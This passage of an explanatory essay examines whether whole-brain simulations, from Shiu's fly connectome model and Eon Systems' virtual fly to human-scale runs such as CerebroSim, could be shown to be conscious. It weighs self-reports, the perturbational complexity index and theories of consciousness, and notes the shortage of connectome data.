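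Some correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding when the sugar was weak and not when it was strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent agreed with the experiments, or 84 percent excluding the light-activation tests.

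The model failed to reproduce the effect of a neuron called Phantom. In real flies, activating Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably because Phantom inhibits a second neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, all neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting the second neuron has no effect. The model also failed for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever inhibition is constant or neuromodulators are important, and they don't trust its exact firing rates.

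Like the lattice gas, this model leaves out a great deal and still gets some things right, mostly which neurons respond to a taste or a touch and whether a particular motor neuron fires. These are a small part of what a fly's brain does.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The company released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

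The fly's brain is mostly the model by Shiu, who is now the company's head of engineering. Its body is a published physics model with 87 joints. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, switch on the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
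3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, such as two for steering and one for walking forward.
4. Separate controllers convert these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. The team set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. It also added a model of the fly's visual system, but called its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected what the simulated fly did.

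Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That's reasonable for many purposes, but it means the simulated brain was steering a body that could already walk.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published the details, so Turaga couldn't tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to describe the fly as "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

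Turaga's objection is strongest for walking. For feeding, Shiu's earlier experiment already showed that shuffled wiring doesn't work. Eon could repeat that experiment with the complete virtual fly to see which behaviours remain. The controllers would probably still move the legs realistically, but the fly might no longer stop to eat when it touched sugar.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted a deliberately absurd counterpart. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's brain to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

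The simulated brain consisted of all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. The strength of each connection came from the number of synapses in the worm's connectome, and its sign came from the neurotransmitter. The researchers never adjusted these connections.

The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. The program mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects, so a neuron that responds to smells in a worm might have received the angle of a fly's leg.

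An artificial neural network then took the activity of the worm's motor neurons as input, compressed it into 16 numbers and calculated the forces for 42 motors in the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many slightly different actions, scores each one and adjusts the network toward those that score well. Actions scored well when they made the legs move like those of real flies in recordings.

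The virtual animal walked realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons fired rhythmically because the moving legs kept sending rhythmic signals back to them. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about either animal, and that a simulation can behave realistically without being biologically realistic.

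They also say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning happened elsewhere. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle and flies walk rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped. The wiring might do worse at a task such as navigating by sight.

One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues would have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. They couldn't have known from the walking. They would have had to examine the model's internal workings, for example by silencing a neuron in the model and the same neuron in a living animal and comparing the results. Shiu's model passed many tests of this kind, but the sphinx can't be tested this way because no animal has its combination of brain and body.

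The sphinx is a stronger warning than the simulated starlings that flock under the wrong rule, because the starlings' rule at least roughly approximated what birds do, while the sphinx had the brain of the wrong animal. A virtual person could likewise walk, talk and complain of headaches even if its internal workings had little in common with those of a human brain.

### Mouse and human brains

Larger simulations are harder to check because researchers have far less data to compare them with. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute, which took part, says the simulated neurons have many compartments, each with its own ion flows and voltage, which makes them much more detailed than those in the fly model.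 The simulation shows the cortex at rest.

But the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, so nobody has a complete wiring diagram of the cortex to put into such a simulation. The university says scientists could use the simulation to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and even consciousness. They can compare simulated seizures with real ones, but it isn't clear what they would compare when studying consciousness.

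Simulations on the scale of the human brain use simpler neurons. The Japanese research institute RIKEN has reported one with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. It reproduced some of the brain waves of a person at rest. Matching brain waves is a weak test because many quite different networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons produce similar rhythms.

News reports have also described plans for a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. In the team's own paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran their largest network, with 230 million neurons, on an Italian computer, Leonardo. They projected from measurements of how much memory the method needs that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons, the number in the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing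 to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, went further than the paper and wrote that the team had shown it could run a network of that size on JUPITER.

The network on Leonardo also isn't a model of a real cortex. It has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and each neuron receives 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons. Golosio and colleagues chose it to test their software, and it suits that purpose well. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, said that it is possible to make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations *of* the brain.

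In September 2026 a Chinese team reached full human scale. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team based the wiring on magnetic resonance scans of the brain, which is more realistic than connecting neurons at random. But these scans show only regions and large bundles of nerve fibres. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and the scans don't show the synapses between them, so a program that starts from such scans has to fill in those connections by rule.

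To save memory, Feng and colleagues designed the program to regenerate synapses when it needs them, instead of storing them all. A program can regenerate a synapse from a formula only if the synapse holds nothing that the person has learned, so the model is far from a particular person's brain.

### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained", and consider the shortage of data a more fundamental problem than a lack of memory or computing power. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. People had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of the neurons in it.

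The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images would take at least a zettabyte (a billion terabytes).

A complete connectome wouldn't be enough either. Researchers make one by slicing up a dead brain, but they need a living brain to learn how neurons respond, and they very rarely have both kinds of data from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, in which researchers can switch individual neurons on and off, record the effects and then map the wiring. If researchers learn to predict what a neuron does from its structure, they might be able to do the same for larger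 brains, in which nobody can record every cell.

CerebroSim supports premise 3's claim that a computer can run the rules, at least for simple neurons. The shortage of data affects the premise's other claim, that researchers can find the rules.

### Asking the simulation

If researchers solve these problems and simulate an adult's brain, they can compare the simulation's firing with recordings and its behaviour with the person's. But consciousness has no agreed measure, as flocking has in alignment, so they have to rely on less direct evidence.

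The obvious way to judge success is to ask the simulation whether it is conscious. A faithful simulation of an adult's brain, with a simulated body to hear and speak with, would say yes. It would describe the redness of a tomato, and it might wonder how mere computation could produce such an experience. If it said nothing of the kind, something would be wrong with the simulation, because the original person talks this way.

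Chalmers's 2018 paper *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* helps explain why the answer wouldn't settle much. The hard problem is to explain why brain activity comes with experience, and the meta-problem is to explain why people *say* there is a hard problem. Talking is behaviour, so neuroscientists should be able to explain it in terms of what neurons do. As with the simulated Mary, the same rules would then produce the answer whether or not the simulation was conscious.

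Probability theory makes the point more precise. When you hear the simulation's claim, you should update your odds that it is conscious like this:

new odds = old odds × P(claim if conscious) / P(claim if not conscious)

If the simulation is faithful, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. Someone who gave it a 30 percent chance of being conscious before it spoke should still give it about 30 percent.

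The claim would be more useful if you weren't sure how faithful the simulation was. Someone who thinks a faithful simulation would be conscious could then treat the claim as a sign that the neural rules were right. Even then, the digital sphinx is a reason for caution, since a programmer could train a very different network to make the same claim.

This reasoning is weaker when applied to what other people say about their experiences. When a friend says that her tooth hurts, you also know that she has the same kind of brain as you, made of the same material. A simulated brain would share your brain's organisation at most.

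A chatbot's claim to be conscious is weaker evidence than a simulated brain's, because a chatbot learns to talk about experience from what people have written. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested testing an AI that has had no access to human talk about consciousness. If it came up with the idea of an inner life by itself, it couldn't be repeating what it had read. Researchers could run a similar test on a brain simulation by simulating a child who grows up without hearing about consciousness. If the simulated child came up with the hard problem, that would show that the brain's organisation is enough to produce the puzzlement. It wouldn't show that the child felt anything, because the neural rules would produce the same puzzlement either way.

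### A measure from the clinic

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who are awake but don't respond. One of the best tools for this is the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. It measures how complicated the brain's response is to a sudden disturbance:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head makes a patch of cortex fire.
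2. Electrodes on the scalp record the next few tenths of a second. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred. It fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse had a clear effect and 0 elsewhere.
4. The computer compresses the table, much as it would compress a file. The harder the table is to compress, the higher the index.

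The formula is:

index = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

L is the number of entries in the table, and c is the number of different patterns the compression finds. H corrects for the share of 1s, since a table that is nearly all 0s is always easy to compress. The index is close to 0 for a very regular table and close to 1 for a random one.

In deep sleep, the response to the pulse stays near the coil or spreads as a simple wave, so the table is repetitive and compresses well. In someone who is awake, brain regions respond differently from one another and at different times. In the 2013 study, people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67, while people in deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics scored between 0.12 and 0.31.

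In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 classified all of them correctly, including people who were dreaming and people under the anaesthetic ketamine, who don't respond but often report vivid experiences when they wake up. The researchers then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Scores were above the threshold in 36 of the 38 patients who showed small but definite signs of consciousness, and in 9 of the 43 who showed no signs. Those 9 may have been conscious without being able to show it.

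This index is the closest scientists have come to an alignment score for consciousness, and it can be calculated for a simulated brain. Jennifer Goldman and colleagues calculated it in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023). They divided the human cortex into several dozen regions, used a few equations to model the average activity of each, and connected the regions as brain scans suggest. The model has a wake-like mode and a sleep-like mode, and its responses to a pulse are more complex in the wake-like mode. Few people would conclude that the model is conscious in that mode. Other researchers have calculated a version of the index for slices of ferret cortex in a dish.

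The index works in people because everyone in the benchmark group had a human brain and could report on their experience. Among human brains, complex responses are correlated with consciousness, but no one has shown that consciousness is a complex response in the way that a flock's alignment is the agreement of its members' headings. A programmer could easily write a program that responded to every simulated pulse with complex activity and did nothing else.

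It also isn't obvious where to measure. The index grew out of ideas in integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on the physical system itself. A defender of that theory would say that simulated electrodes on a simulated scalp measure the wrong thing, and that you should disturb the computer's chips instead.

The index is still a good test of whether a simulation has the right rules. A simulated brain given simulated propofol should score below the threshold at about the same dose as a real patient. If it doesn't, the model is missing something that matters for consciousness in people.

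### Relying on a theory

Researchers could also choose a theory of consciousness and check whether the simulation meets its conditions. For example, according to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Researchers could look for this kind of broadcasting among the simulated neurons, and if they found it, many supporters of the theory would count the simulation as conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory would disagree if the program ran on an ordinary computer, and so would Pockett and Seth.

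Experiments haven't yet shown which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on beforehand. The researchers showed images to 256 people while recording their brain activity. Some results fitted each theory, but others contradicted central predictions of both. Even if the results had clearly favored one theory, they would have supported it only for human brains.

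Someone who can't decide between the theories can give each a probability. Suppose you think there is a 40 percent chance that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and that otherwise no program is conscious. If you are 50 percent sure that a particular simulation has the right organisation, the probability that it is conscious is:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Better data and more tests on animals might make you 90 percent sure of the organisation, which would raise the result to 0.36. But however good the simulation gets, the result can't exceed 0.4 unless you become more confident that organisation is enough.
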